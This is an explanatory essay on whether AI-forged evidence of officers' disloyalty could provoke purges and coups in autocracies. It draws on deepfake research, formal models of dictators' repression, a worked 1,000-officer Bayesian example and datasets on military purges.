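# Could AI-forged evidence of disloyalty destabilize militaries and chains of command?

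## What the worry is and how forged evidence could lead to a purge

Forged evidence of disloyalty is a document, recording, message or data file that someone has made or altered to make an officer appear to be plotting, spying or about to defect. Such forgeries are much older than computers, but artificial intelligence (AI) has made them cheaper to produce and more lifelike. It has done so through synthetic media (audio, video, images or text that AI generates or alters), especially deepfakes, which imitate a real person. According to an essay on governments' use of deepfakes in The Republic of Agora (2024), it is "only a matter of time" before someone uses fabricated audio and video to accuse military leaders of things they never did.

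A ruler who already fears a coup might believe forged evidence of disloyalty and remove loyal officers. The purge might leave the armed forces worse led, more frightened or more likely to misjudge an enemy. The danger is greatest in autocracies, where few people can tell the ruler to wait, and in states with nuclear weapons.

### Purges and the rulers who carry them out

A purge is the removal of officers or security officials for political reasons, whether by dismissal, demotion, arrest or killing, though the political scientist Austin Matthews notes in *Political purges and their importance for dictators* that some scholars use the word only for removals that end in prison or death. Matthews treats a purge as two decisions. The ruler first chooses whether to demote the target or expel them from the regime. After an expulsion, the ruler either leaves the person in obscurity or imposes exile,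 prison or death. In July 1979, for example, Saddam Hussein had just become president of Iraq when he began a massive purge of the ruling Baath Party and the Revolutionary Command Council, as the RAND analyst James Quinlivan (1999) recounts in *Coup-Proofing*.

Rulers can also protect themselves through what Quinlivan calls coup-proofing, measures that make a military coup harder. In Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, these included a second armed force alongside the regular army and several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watched the army and one another and reported separately to the leader. The rulers had reason to fear a coup. Quinlivan counts 55 attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful. More recently, on 7 December 2025, soldiers tried to seize power in Benin, which *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* (Trenkov-Wermuth and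 Noyes, 2026) describes as having been one of West Africa's few remaining democratic anchors. The political scientist Erica De Bruin argues in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021) that although rival forces make a coup harder to carry out, they also cause resentment in the army that can lead to new attempts.

In a personalist regime, one person controls appointments and policy, rather than a party or a junta. *Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) gives Muammar Qaddafi's Libya as an example. It lists a leader's control over major appointments and promotions in the security apparatus as one sign of personalism in an autocracy. In such a regime, forged evidence of disloyalty could lead to a purge even if it convinced only the leader.

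The chain of command is the line of authority that orders follow from the political leader to the units that carry them out. For American nuclear weapons, it is very short at the top. The law does not require the president to consult anyone before ordering their use (Dumbacher 2025, *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*), and officers stand ready to launch. Information travels up the same chain, and officers and officials along the way decide what to pass on and how to present it.

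### Forged evidence, forged orders and misleading leaks

A forged order goes down the chain of command in a superior's name and is meant to make soldiers act. In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion, a deepfake showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. *Deepfakes*, from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, attributes its failure to the fake's poor quality, a real video from Zelensky within minutes, and a working internet connection. Armies also have a fairly simple defence against false orders. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) suggests confirming an order through a separate source, such as a verification code.

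Forged evidence mostly goes upward or sideways, to a ruler, an aide or a security service. It can work without any action by the accused officer, who may never learn that it exists and so cannot answer it. A verification code doesn't help, because news of a secret plot naturally comes from outside official channels. Forged evidence is called planted evidence when the forger leaves it where investigators will find it and take it for genuine.

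Byman and colleagues describe how fakes of commanders questioning their superiors' authority could weaken ordinary soldiers' will to fight. The same recording could also be played to the ruler as evidence that the commanders are disloyal.

A leak can do similar harm without containing anything false. An officer's genuine complaint about a failed offensive, or the genuine record of an approved call to a foreign attaché, can look like treason out of context. Herbert Lin's *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) lists "true-but-misleading information" separately from misinformation and disinformation. The distinction matters because a test for signs of AI generation will pass a genuine message, however misleading.

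Much of the writing on deepfakes and nuclear weapons, including Dumbacher's essay, is about another danger, which is that fakes could make an enemy attack appear to be under way. The essay is relevant to how a leader might misread synthetic media under pressure, but a false missile warning and a false accusation against a general reach the leader by different routes and leave very different amounts of time to check them.

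### What AI can fabricate

Forgery tools have changed quickly. In January 2023 Byman and colleagues described TREAD, a research system at Northwestern University that made a target appear to say things they had not said. It needed a 15-to-20-minute video of an actor, a good photograph and a voice recording of the target, several hours of training, and hardware that might cost up to $10,000. By May 2026 real-time voice cloning and "one-shot" face animation, which works from a single example, were possible on consumer hardware, according to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). The survey also describes a January 2024 fraud against the company Arup, in which fake participants in a video conference authorized transfers of $25 million. That case is closer to a forged order than to forged evidence, but it shows a fake deceiving people inside an organization who had business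 reasons to be careful.

A fake video no longer has to start from footage of the person it shows. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) describe a move from tampering with recordings to "event fabrication", in which a model produces a whole scene from a written description. Such a model could produce video of people plotting at a meeting that never took place. They also stress that generating a fake costs less than authenticating one thoroughly. On audio, JD Supra's legal commentary on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions research in which listeners mistook AI voices for real ones.

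Forged text gets less attention than forged video but may matter more, because a conspiracy usually leaves letters and messages rather than film. Lin points out that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, generate new text in enormous volumes and require far less expertise than older methods. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that criminals increasingly use high-quality AI text and images, including for blackmail and defamation. Forging a memorandum in an officer's style, or months of messages with consistent names, dates and tone, no longer requires a team of writers. Making the forgery match outside facts is harder. A long correspondence contains many claims about where people were and who wrote to whom, and the other party's records may contradict any of them, however fluent the prose.

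### Five steps from forgery to damage

For a forgery to destabilize an army, five things have to happen in turn:

1. Someone makes the forgery.
2. It reaches a person with power over officers' careers or lives.
3. That person believes it, or at least finds it too plausible to ignore.
4. That person acts on it.
5. The action does damage beyond the officer accused.

AI mostly affects how forged evidence is made and whether it is believed. The other steps depend on institutions and the people in them. An aide may throw the file away before the ruler sees it, although in a coup-proofed regime several agencies report separately to the top, which gives a forger more than one route to the ruler. A ruler who half believes an accusation may just watch the officer for a while, or may judge that a general with loyal troops is too dangerous to arrest. Dismissing one colonel may change very little. Wider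 damage is more likely when the punishment is harsh. Matthews observes that executions can signal strength but can also alarm surviving members of the elite, who fear that they will be next.

People can also wrongly reject genuine evidence. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the war in Sudan, distinguishes real deepfakes, which lead people to believe falsehoods, from merely suspected ones, which teach people to reject the truth. A guilty officer could exploit that suspicion by calling a genuine recording fake. This benefit to the guilty has been known since 2018 as the liar's dividend, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as a standard feature of modern conflict.

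A forger's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If, purely for illustration, each of the five steps has an even chance of success, a single attempt succeeds about 3 percent of the time ((½)⁵ = 1/32). A forger who makes fifty independent attempts at those odds has roughly an 80 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (31/32)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.80). Real attempts are not independent, because a leader who catches one forgery will probably examine the next more closely, or may conclude that somebody close by is plotting after all.

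### Who would forge the evidence

A foreign adversary that forges evidence of disloyalty wants the other side to damage its own army. Intelligence services ran comparable operations during the Cold War. Byman and colleagues recall that the Czechoslovak secret service spread false claims that leading West German politicians had collaborated with the Nazis, and that American intelligence, posing as East Germany's trade ministry, wrote to the country's foreign customers that it could accept no more orders. Militaries have shown interest in using AI for such operations. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, a journalist reported in March 2023 on a procurement document in which US Special Operations Command sought a deepfake capability. An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, urged American forces to use fakes that would "sow self-defeating insecurity within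 an enemy unit". AI lets an adversary produce fluent language and imitate a familiar voice, and it brings this kind of deception within reach of smaller states, but it does not supply a messenger whom the ruler trusts or knowledge of what the accused officer was really doing at the time.

A rival inside the regime, such as a general who wants a colleague's post or the head of a competing security agency, may have both. The rival knows how the accused talks and what the ruler fears, and coup-proofing may have provided a direct channel to the ruler. But rivals tended to lack the skill to forge a voice or a convincing file, so they needed specialists, any of whom could later reveal the forgery. Consumer software removes much of the need for specialists, so AI probably changes the rival's position more than anyone else's.

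When a leader, or a security service working on the leader's behalf, forges the evidence, it only has to convince the officer corps, a court or the public, who might otherwise object to the removal of a popular commander. But a regime that can extract confessions can already produce false evidence easily, as the Soviet purge of 1937 showed, so AI adds comparatively little. It might provide a recording where there would have been only a signed statement, or help make a case against someone who has fled abroad and can't be interrogated. Outsiders and rivals may therefore gain most from AI forgery, because they usually cannot arrest and interrogate the people they accuse. (A security service that forges evidence to deceive its own leader counts as a rival.)

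### The case for the worry and the case against it

A ruler who ignores a true warning of a coup can lose everything, whereas the harm from wrongly judging a loyal officer disloyal may not show until the next war. Weak evidence can therefore be enough to prompt a purge, and AI can supply it in any quantity. In a personalist regime, few people can object. The accused officer, especially if jailed, cannot broadcast a reply within minutes as Zelensky did. If the purge then frightens other officers into plotting, their plots will seem to confirm the original forgery. The danger might also spread beyond the country. In *The Rise of Personalist Leaders Is Fueling Unpredictable Global Conflict*, Erica Frantz told Gultasli that leaders without domestic constraints make it hard for two sides to work out each other's real red lines, which raises the chance of war. For nuclear-armed states, Drollette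 (2026), in *Introduction*, quotes Lin's warning that AI could add to the risk of escalation by overloading analysts and shortening the time for decisions. A leadership that had just dismissed its experienced officers would face that pressure with fewer people able to tell it that something looked wrong.

The case against this worry is that a lack of forgeries has never limited purges. A ruler who wants to remove a general can use a rumour, a forced confession or no evidence at all, so on this view AI would leave the number of purges about the same. Byman and colleagues, who take the military uses of deepfakes seriously, still expect that they "will often fail", and that even those which people believe will rarely decide much. A ruler who knows that any recording might be synthetic also has a reason to trust recordings less and rely on informants and surveillance instead, which would protect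 some loyal officers and some real plotters. A similar argument has been made about elections. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) cites an analysis of 78 election deepfakes whose title includes the claim that political misinformation "is not an AI problem". The parallel is loose, because voters are a mass audience and a dictator is one frightened person, but the objection still applies. If demand for accusations drives purges, making accusations easier to fabricate need not lead to many more purges.

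## Models of a leader who cannot tell who is loyal

Easier forgery may lead to more purges, depending partly on what rulers do with evidence they know is unreliable. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of this problem, mostly to explain Stalin's terror, palace coups and the mediocrity of many dictators' ministers. Each model below includes something a forger could change, such as how well the police can tell friends from enemies or how safe a general feels, though none includes a forger.

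### Why a rational dictator might punish the innocent

Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, model a population in which a share α are enemies of the regime and the rest are "passive" people who would leave the dictator alone. The dictator falls if enemies make up more than a share θ of the population, so a higher θ means a more secure dictator. The dictator knows α and θ but not which people are enemies. The secret police label each person "enemy" or "passive", and each label is correct with probability ρ, which lies between one half (a coin toss) and one.

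Because most people are passive, even good police will wrongly label many of them. Among the people labelled enemies, the share who really are enemies is

q = ρα / [ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α)].

The dictator then eliminates just enough of the labelled people, by execution or imprisonment, to bring the share of enemies down to θ. As a share of the population, that number is

m* = (α − θ) / (q − θ).

The numerator is the excess of enemies over the safe level. The denominator is the progress each elimination makes, and it subtracts θ because every elimination also shrinks the population. As the police get worse, q falls, the denominator shrinks and m* grows.

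Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of people are enemies and that the dictator is safe once enemies make up no more than 5 percent of those who remain. With perfect information, the dictator eliminates 5.3 percent of the population, all of them enemies. If the police are right 90 percent of the time, the dictator eliminates 11 percent, and half of the victims are innocent. At 70 percent accuracy, the dictator eliminates 32 percent, and nearly four in five victims are innocent. Below about 68 percent accuracy, even eliminating everyone the police label an enemy would not make the dictator safe.

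The published version of this model, *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011), concludes that when information about enemies is poor, a rational dictator will kill and imprison people who are not enemies, and will do so knowingly rather than because he has been fooled.

Forged evidence would lower ρ, which would make any purge larger. But it would also make repression less worthwhile, because the dictator would have to eliminate more people to be equally safe. Gregory and colleagues show that poor information makes the alternative in their model, holding elections, relatively more attractive. An army has no exact equivalent of elections, though a ruler could buy officers' loyalty or share power with them.

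The three economists compare the model with Stalin's campaigns. In 1930 the police were looking for kulaks, better-off peasants whose livestock anyone could see, and they executed or imprisoned about a third of the people they arrested. In 1937 they were looking for hidden political enemies, and they executed or imprisoned 85 percent. Stalin told citizens to report suspicions even if they were right only 5 percent of the time. The increase fits the model, which implies that worse information raises the ratio of convictions to arrests. But 85 percent is higher than the economists' formula for that ratio allows. The formula assumes that police arrest people at random and judge them more accurately than a coin toss would, and under those assumptions the ratio can never exceed one half. The economists acknowledge that three campaigns in one country can agree or disagree with the model but cannot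 test it.

Applying the model to officers requires some caution. It is explicitly about the mass repression of ordinary citizens, not Stalin's purge of his rivals. It also assumes that the secret police want what the dictator wants, an assumption that a forger inside the regime would violate. The paper's own evidence casts doubt on that assumption. In the Perm region, the police arrested 4,142 people in an operation against ethnic Germans, but only 390 of them were German.

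### Able subordinates and suspicious allies

A ruler who receives a recording of a general plotting needs an aide competent enough to examine it, but a competent aide may also be dangerous. Egorov and Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* models this loyalty–competence trade-off, in which a ruler chooses between able subordinates and weaker but more loyal ones. In the model, plotters may try to win over the vizier, the ruler's chief subordinate. A well-informed vizier can tell which plotters are likely to succeed, and so knows when betrayal would benefit him. Dictators, especially weak ones, therefore hire mediocre but loyal people. Sonin later called it a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), good for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts.

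If the model is roughly right, the rulers most afraid of a coup have the aides least able to spot a forgery. These rulers may also need less proof against an able general than against a dull one, because they already treat ability as a reason for suspicion. If so, forgeries would tend to remove the officers the army most needs.

In Egorov and Sonin's model, the danger comes from an outside plotter. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, describes newer work with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja in which the subordinate may personally seize power. In their model, a bumbling ruler, such as Idi Amin in Uganda, does best with no right-hand man at all. Most rulers choose someone neither too incompetent nor too able, as Stalin did with Molotov. Only a very competent ruler, such as Atatürk in Turkey, can comfortably keep a gifted deputy. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off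 in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) treats loyalty as a choice the subordinate makes in each period. An officer who was loyal when the forger began work may therefore not stay loyal after discovering the forged accusation.

Rulers have good reason to watch the people around them. According to Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, regime insiders removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008 and whose manner of exit is clear. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) models a dictator who tries to gain power at the expense of allies, who can deter this only by threatening a coup. That threat still restrains the ruler in a contested dictatorship, but in an established one the ruler has grown too strong for the allies to remove.

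*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) shows that secrecy can turn a ruler and the ruler's allies against each other even when everyone keeps their word. The ruler promises the allies a share of the proceeds of government. In a crisis there is nothing to share, but only the ruler can see whether there is a crisis. When the ruler reports one and pays nothing, the allies cannot tell bad luck from theft. If they always accepted the excuse, the ruler would always use it, so they have to be ready to back a challenger whenever a crisis is reported, even if it is real. If, for illustration, a crisis happens one year in five and a rebellion has a one-in-four chance of succeeding, an honest ruler has a 5 percent chance of being overthrown each year.

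A forged recording of the ruler planning to exclude the allies could have the same effect as a false report of a crisis. So officers and the ruler can each come to suspect the other, and a forger could try to create suspicion on both sides.

Boix and Svolik argue that regular councils help because they let the allies check what the ruler tells them. Svolik adds that councils keep misperceptions from growing into confrontations. But councils only work while the allies can still threaten the ruler. After the purges of 1936–38, the Soviet Politburo kept its formal rules, but Stalin decided when and where it met and who attended. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) likewise argue that a power-sharing deal needs a means of enforcement as well as a division of the spoils. A committee that can examine a suspicious file protects the accused officer only if the ruler has to take its findings into account.

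One wrongful removal can also lead to others. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) describes a model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which any group within a ruling coalition can eliminate the rest if it has more power, and nobody can credibly promise that the eliminations will stop there. The paper's example of a stable coalition has five members with power 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 (the last representing Stalin). The four weaker members have a combined power of 22, enough to hold the strongest in check. If a forged accusation removed any one of them, the other three would have at most 19, and the ruler could eliminate them all. Real power is much harder to measure, but the example shows how purging one member of a finely balanced coalition could endanger others.

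### An illustration with 1,000 officers

Invented numbers can help show how forgeries affect a leader's judgement. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 officers, or 2 percent, are disloyal, and that incriminating material turns up on about 40 percent of the disloyal officers and 0.5 percent of the loyal ones. The leader then has 13 suspects, of whom 8 are disloyal and about 5 are loyal, so 62 percent of the suspects are disloyal.

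Now suppose that forgeries raise the rate for loyal officers to 5 percent. The material still points to the same 8 plotters, but it now also points to 49 loyal officers, so only 14 percent of the 57 suspects are guilty. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, incriminating material used to multiply the odds of guilt by 80 (40 ÷ 0.5) and now multiplies them by only 8 (40 ÷ 5).

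What happens next depends on how much suspicion a leader needs before acting, and on whether the leader knows about the forgeries.

| Leader | Without forgeries | With forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the error rate and purges at 10 percent suspicion | Removes 13 officers, 8 of them plotters | Removes 57 officers, 8 of them plotters |
| Knows the error rate and requires 50 percent | Removes the same 13 | Removes nobody and misses the 8 plotters |
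| Does not know about the forgeries (either threshold) | Removes the same 13 | Removes 57, believing that 62 percent are guilty |

The threshold depends on how bad the leader considers each mistake. If leaving a plotter in place does harm M and removing a loyal officer (a false positive) does harm F, a purge is worthwhile once the probability of guilt exceeds F / (F + M). A 50 percent threshold means that the two mistakes are equally bad. A 10 percent threshold means that missing a plotter is nine times as bad as removing a loyal officer. Stalin's 5 percent, if read as a threshold for punishment, would make it 19 times as bad.

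The leader with the 10 percent threshold removes more people but catches no more plotters, and the 12 plotters about whom nothing ever surfaced are still in the army. The cautious leader avoids the false positives but can't use genuine evidence, which helps the guilty much as the liar's dividend does. A forger who wants to weaken an army could benefit from either leader's approach.

The unaware leader may end up believing something worse than the table suggests. To a leader who hasn't thought of forgery, the obvious explanation for a jump from 13 suspects to 57 is that there are more traitors. At the old error rates, 57 suspects would imply about 132 disloyal officers, not 20, and each suspect would look 92 percent likely to be guilty. Forgeries could therefore lead a ruler to believe that a small conspiracy was a very large one, even if no single forgery describes a large one.

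This effect has a limit if the leader knows how common forgeries are. If forgeries pointed to more than 72 loyal officers, the chance that any given suspect was guilty would fall below 10 percent, and even the more suspicious leader would stop acting on the material. A leader who underestimates how common forgeries are risks carrying out a large purge, while one who overestimates it risks ignoring a real plot.

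### When an officer gains by striking first

So far the officers have only waited to see what the ruler would do. But an officer who expects a purge can also try to remove the ruler first. Let w be the officer's chance of surviving by waiting and p the chance that a coup would succeed. If a purge and a failed coup are equally fatal, and the officer wants only to survive, a coup becomes the better choice once

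p > w.

The condition doesn't include loyalty, so an officer who has never wanted power can meet it. A ruler who understands this has a reason to act sooner, which lowers w further.

Officers have more reason to attempt a coup when being purged is as bad as failing in a coup. Suppose an officer has a 40 percent chance of keeping the job if he waits, and values a successful coup at 1, the same as staying in post, and a failed coup at 0. If being purged is also worth 0, a coup needs a better than 40 percent chance of success. If the purge only forces officers into retirement, and he values retirement at 0.5, waiting is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so a coup needs a better than 70 percent chance. Forged evidence of plotting tends to remove this protection against coups. Egorov and Sonin argue that a dictator cannot credibly promise anything milder than death to people who plot and fail, and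 an officer falsely accused of plotting faces the same punishment as a real plotter.

In the example of 1,000 officers, a randomly chosen loyal officer has a 95 percent chance of surviving a purge by the leader with the 10 percent threshold, so only an almost certain coup would be worth the risk. Forgeries alone therefore give the average officer little reason to rebel. But for an officer who learns that a forged file on them exists, the chance of survival, w, may be close to zero. Repeated purges also give loyal officers more reason to rebel. If each round removes a random 5 percent of the remaining loyal officers, the chance of surviving 14 rounds is just under half. About half of the coup attempts in Quinlivan's count of Arab states succeeded, so even an officer with no special reason for fear might do better by joining a coup than by facing that many purges.

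Nobody carries out a coup alone, however, and sounding out colleagues is dangerous. Boix and Svolik include this difficulty. In their model each ally has a slightly different, private impression of what a challenger would offer, and joins the rebellion if the offer looks better than

s* = f(b + r),

where f is the fraction of allies needed for success, b is the benefit of staying with the ruler and r is the punishment for a failed rebellion. An ally who expects to be purged anyway puts a lower value on b, so a smaller offer is enough. If half the allies must join and b and r are both 10, the threshold is 10. An even chance of losing the benefit cuts b to 5 and the threshold to 7.5. The effect is strongest when all the allies share the fear, because each then expects the others to join more readily too. A forged arrest list that circulated among officers could therefore do more to start a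 coup than a forged file that only the ruler saw.

In a similar case in 1957, according to Boix and Svolik, members of the Soviet Politburo suspected that Nikita Khrushchev was preparing to eliminate several of them politically. They suspected this without any forged evidence, and they tried to remove him first but failed.

The same reasoning can harm an officer even after the ruler learns that the evidence was forged, because the ruler also knows that the officer has learned how much danger the accusation posed. If the officer commands troops near the capital, the ruler might decide that reinstatement is too risky.

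### Paranoia or calculation

All of these models assume that rulers weigh how harmful and how likely each outcome is. Many writers on Stalin think he did not. In *Political Paranoia* (1997), the political scientist Robert Robins and the psychiatrist Jerrold Post explain suspicious leaders through their psychology. Vincent Barnett, a critic of the rational account of Stalin, wrote that he had a "power mania" with deep psychological, sociological and intellectual roots. In Barnett's view, Stalin's choices looked rational only to someone already paranoid about his own position.

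The economist Mark Harrison (2005) argues in *Stalin and Our Times* that suspicion on this scale can be explained without illness. He builds on Ronald Wintrobe's "dictator's dilemma", in which the more powerful a dictator becomes, the less he can trust anyone's expressions of loyalty, because nobody dares to express anything else. A dictator can see conspiracies that don't exist or miss real ones, and a cautious dictator will prefer the first mistake. Molotov defended Stalin's purges in these terms many years later, saying "so what if one or two extra heads were chopped off".

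Harrison argues that subordinates who know how a dictator responds to information can slant it to get the decisions they want. A sensible dictator therefore distrusts what close colleagues report and sometimes responds unpredictably on purpose. This offers some protection against forgeries, because a rival with a forged file cannot be sure that it won't bring suspicion on whoever delivers it. But officers who cannot predict the dictator's behaviour cannot make themselves safe by behaving well, which lowers their w.

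Replying to Barnett in *The Rational-Choice Dictator*, Harrison (2006) accepts "paranoia" as a metaphor but not as a diagnosis. He calls Stalin's rationality a hypothesis that lets research proceed, whereas calling Stalin paranoid ends it. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis is true. Harrison explains Stalin's calculated acts by calculation, his capricious ones by the value of being unpredictable, and his persistence with failed policies by the value of a reputation for never giving way. It is hard to think of conduct that this account could not explain.

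The two accounts have different implications for forged evidence. If a ruler is clinically paranoid, the quality of a forgery should matter little. A crude letter that fits the ruler's fears will be as convincing as a perfect recording, and proof that the letter is fake may itself look like part of the plot. Neither AI forgery nor better detection would then change the number of purges much. If the ruler is calculating, the quality of the evidence matters more. The ruler should trust recordings less as fakes spread, and should drop some cases when the evidence is shown to be false. But a calculating ruler who hasn't yet noticed the spread of fakes could carry out the large, mistaken purge in the example above. On this account, the danger is greatest before rulers learn what the technology can do.

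Both accounts allow for enormous purges, so the scale of a purge can't settle the matter. The ruler's response to learning that a particular piece of evidence was false would be more informative, although a calculating ruler might still remove an officer whom the accusation had made dangerous. Finding out how Stalin responded in such cases in 1937 requires archives rather than models.

A calculating ruler can also become steadily more brutal without any change of personality. In the model in *Dictators Walking the Mogadishu Line*, repression is more worthwhile for a ruler who has already done a great deal of wrong. The model has two stable outcomes, one with little repression and one with a lot, and the same person could end up in either. If the model is right, a purge set off by forged evidence might push a fairly moderate ruler towards the harsher outcome, and exposing the forgery would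 not necessarily bring the ruler back.

### What the models leave out

In these models, errors arise by chance or from secrecy, whereas a forger chooses targets, can see which accusations the ruler believed, and can try again. The 1,000-officer example spreads false material evenly across the loyal officers, but an adversary would probably aim it at the best commanders, or at the one general the others trust. Gregory and colleagues give every elimination the same cost, c. In an army that cost surely rises as a purge continues, because the replacements have less experience and fewer people are left to train them.

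The models also treat each suspect separately. But a forged exchange of messages can implicate everyone named in it, and an officer under interrogation may name others. One forgery could therefore produce a group of suspects who seem to confirm one another's guilt, and a ruler who treated each case as independent evidence would be far too confident that they were guilty.

Most of these models also give the ruler too few choices, either eliminating a suspect or doing nothing. Rulers can instead put a suspect under surveillance or transfer him to a post without troops, which does less harm if the accusation is false. An officer who expects a dull posting or a pension also has much less reason to attempt a coup than one who expects to be shot.

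## Statistical studies of purges, coups and military performance

The models show how bad information could enlarge a purge, but they can't show how often rulers purge officers or what prompts them to do it. To study those questions, political scientists have compiled records of purges across dozens of countries. A convincing forgery could start a purge if rulers mostly act when they come to believe that officers are plotting. But if they mostly purge when officers are too weak to resist, a forgery may affect who is removed more than whether a purge happens.

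### How often rulers purge their armies

*Purging Militaries* (2021) introduces Jun Koga Sudduth's Military Purges in Dictatorships dataset, which covers 1,007 purges and 566 leaders in 116 authoritarian countries from 1965 to 2005. Sudduth's team searched a news digest and the reports of four news organizations for words such as "purge", "sack" and "reshuffle". They counted every case in which a ruler dismissed, demoted, arrested, jailed or killed military officers, or forced them to resign. They also counted purges of police and paramilitary officers and of defence and interior ministers. For each purge, the team recorded the date, the ranks and number of the victims, whether the ruler used violence, and the apparent reasons.

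The definition is broad because rulers often present political removals as punishment for incompetence or corruption. The team included removals explained this way and labelled them so that other researchers can leave them out.

The dataset's entries for Bolivia include removals by three leaders. In 1970 General Ovando removed the chief of staff, General Torres, amid rumours of a coup plot by left-wing officers. The dataset lists this as a peaceful purge of one top officer. By 1971 Torres was president and removing officers who supported a rival. Later that year another president, Banzer, dropped an interior minister who had helped bring him to power.

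In an average year, about one autocracy in four purged its military at least once. The rate was between 24 and 26 percent in Asia, Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, and the Middle East and North Africa, and 18 percent in Latin America. Most leaders never carried out a violent purge, meaning one with arrests, jailings or killings, so the typical purge may be little more than a forced retirement. A few leaders carried out violent purges repeatedly, and leaders who had purged once were likely to do it again.

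Violent purges were more common among military and rebel leaders who lasted more than ten years. Sudduth suggests that leaders may need to consolidate power before using violence against the army, or that those who last may have been capable of such violence from the start.

News reports will have missed some purges, though Sudduth argues that rulers have reason to publicize them as a warning to others. The dataset also omits seven countries for lack of information, including North Korea, Libya and East Germany. Though few, these omissions matter because an accused officer would find it hardest to expose a forgery in closed regimes like these.

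### Rulers purge when officers are weak

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers tend to purge when they are least afraid of a coup, because a purge can provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. In Uganda, for example, President Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Within 17 hours the army had taken the main state buildings and arrested Sharif.

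Sudduth's model has two periods. A purge takes time to work, because dismissed officers still have followers and their replacements have not yet taken control. In the meantime the officers can attempt a coup, which would succeed with probability p₁. If they wait, their chance in the second period would normally be p₂, but a purge of severity c reduces it to p₂ / (1 + c). They will put up with the purge as long as waiting leaves them no worse off, so the harshest purge that the ruler can get away with is

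c* = p₂ / p₁ − 1.

Suppose a coup would have a 10 percent chance of success now and a 30 percent chance once the officers had reorganized. Then c* is 2, and the ruler can cut the officers' future chance to 10 percent without provoking them. If the officers are already as strong as they expect to be, c* is zero and any purge would trigger a coup. Rulers should therefore purge while officers are temporarily weak.

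One such time is just after a successful coup. The coup has shown that the new ruler had enough armed support to take power, so officers who dislike him expect little help from colleagues. That information soon goes out of date, and the risk to the ruler rises again. In Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in 1969 and within months dismissed three of the officers who had put him there. One of them, Major el Atta, later attempted a coup, but other officers refused to join him and he was executed.

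Sudduth tested the argument on 438 leaders in 111 countries from 1969 to 2003, counting only political removals. On this narrower definition, leaders purged in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. Leaders who had taken power by coup were less likely than others to lose it by coup during roughly their first three years, and more likely to purge during roughly their first six. Other leaders purged least at the very start of their rule.

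The data exclude officers who resisted the coup, and the pattern remained when Sudduth also excluded officers with ties to the previous government. This is evidence against the objection that new rulers are simply clearing out the old government's men.

A second test compared each leader's estimated coup risk with the usual level in that country. Purges were more likely when the risk was below that level. Sudduth's estimates imply that a one-percentage-point fall in coup risk raises the odds of a purge of the highest-ranking officers by roughly 10 percent.

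Nobody can observe the risk of a coup directly, so Sudduth estimated it from the leader's time in office, the economy, military spending and similar facts. The second test therefore depends on the accuracy of that estimate. Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, point out that the idea of a safe period after a coup is hard to reconcile with an earlier finding by Londregan and Poole that a successful coup raised the risk of another for up to six years.

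A failed coup may provide a similar opportunity. Sudduth made that argument in an earlier dissertation, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, under the name Jun Koga. Timoneda and Chin also find that dictators rapidly gather power after a failed coup, which gives them both a motive and an opportunity. Forgery might succeed most easily at this time, because the ruler already knows that a plot existed and is looking for the rest of the plotters. The forger may only need to add a name to a genuine list.

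### Who is purged, and how

Sudduth's argument is mainly about timing. In *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, Goldring and Matthews (2021) studied which people rulers remove by following 572 members of 16 ruling bodies, such as politburos, juntas and cabinets, between 1922 and 2020. Rulers purged 91 of them, or 16 percent. They purged 32 percent of the founding members, who had joined when the regime began, but only 11 percent of those who joined later.

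Goldring and Matthews think founders are more dangerous because they negotiated their own positions, filled their departments with supporters and got to know one another before taking power. A military or security background made no clear difference.

The founders' punishments were different too.

| After the purge | Founding members | Later members |
|---|---|---|
| Prison or house arrest | 23 | 8 |
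| Execution | 2 | 20 |
| Exile | 9 | 1 |
| No further punishment | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 46 | 45 |

Prison separates a dangerous rival from his followers without making him a martyr. In *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, Goldring and Matthews add that leaders who execute challengers often face coups or assassination attempts.

The two researchers chose the 16 bodies for variety rather than at random, and 160 of the 572 people sat in the Soviet Politburo. The main result still held when they left out each body one at a time. The evidence about punishments is weaker because it comes from only 91 people.

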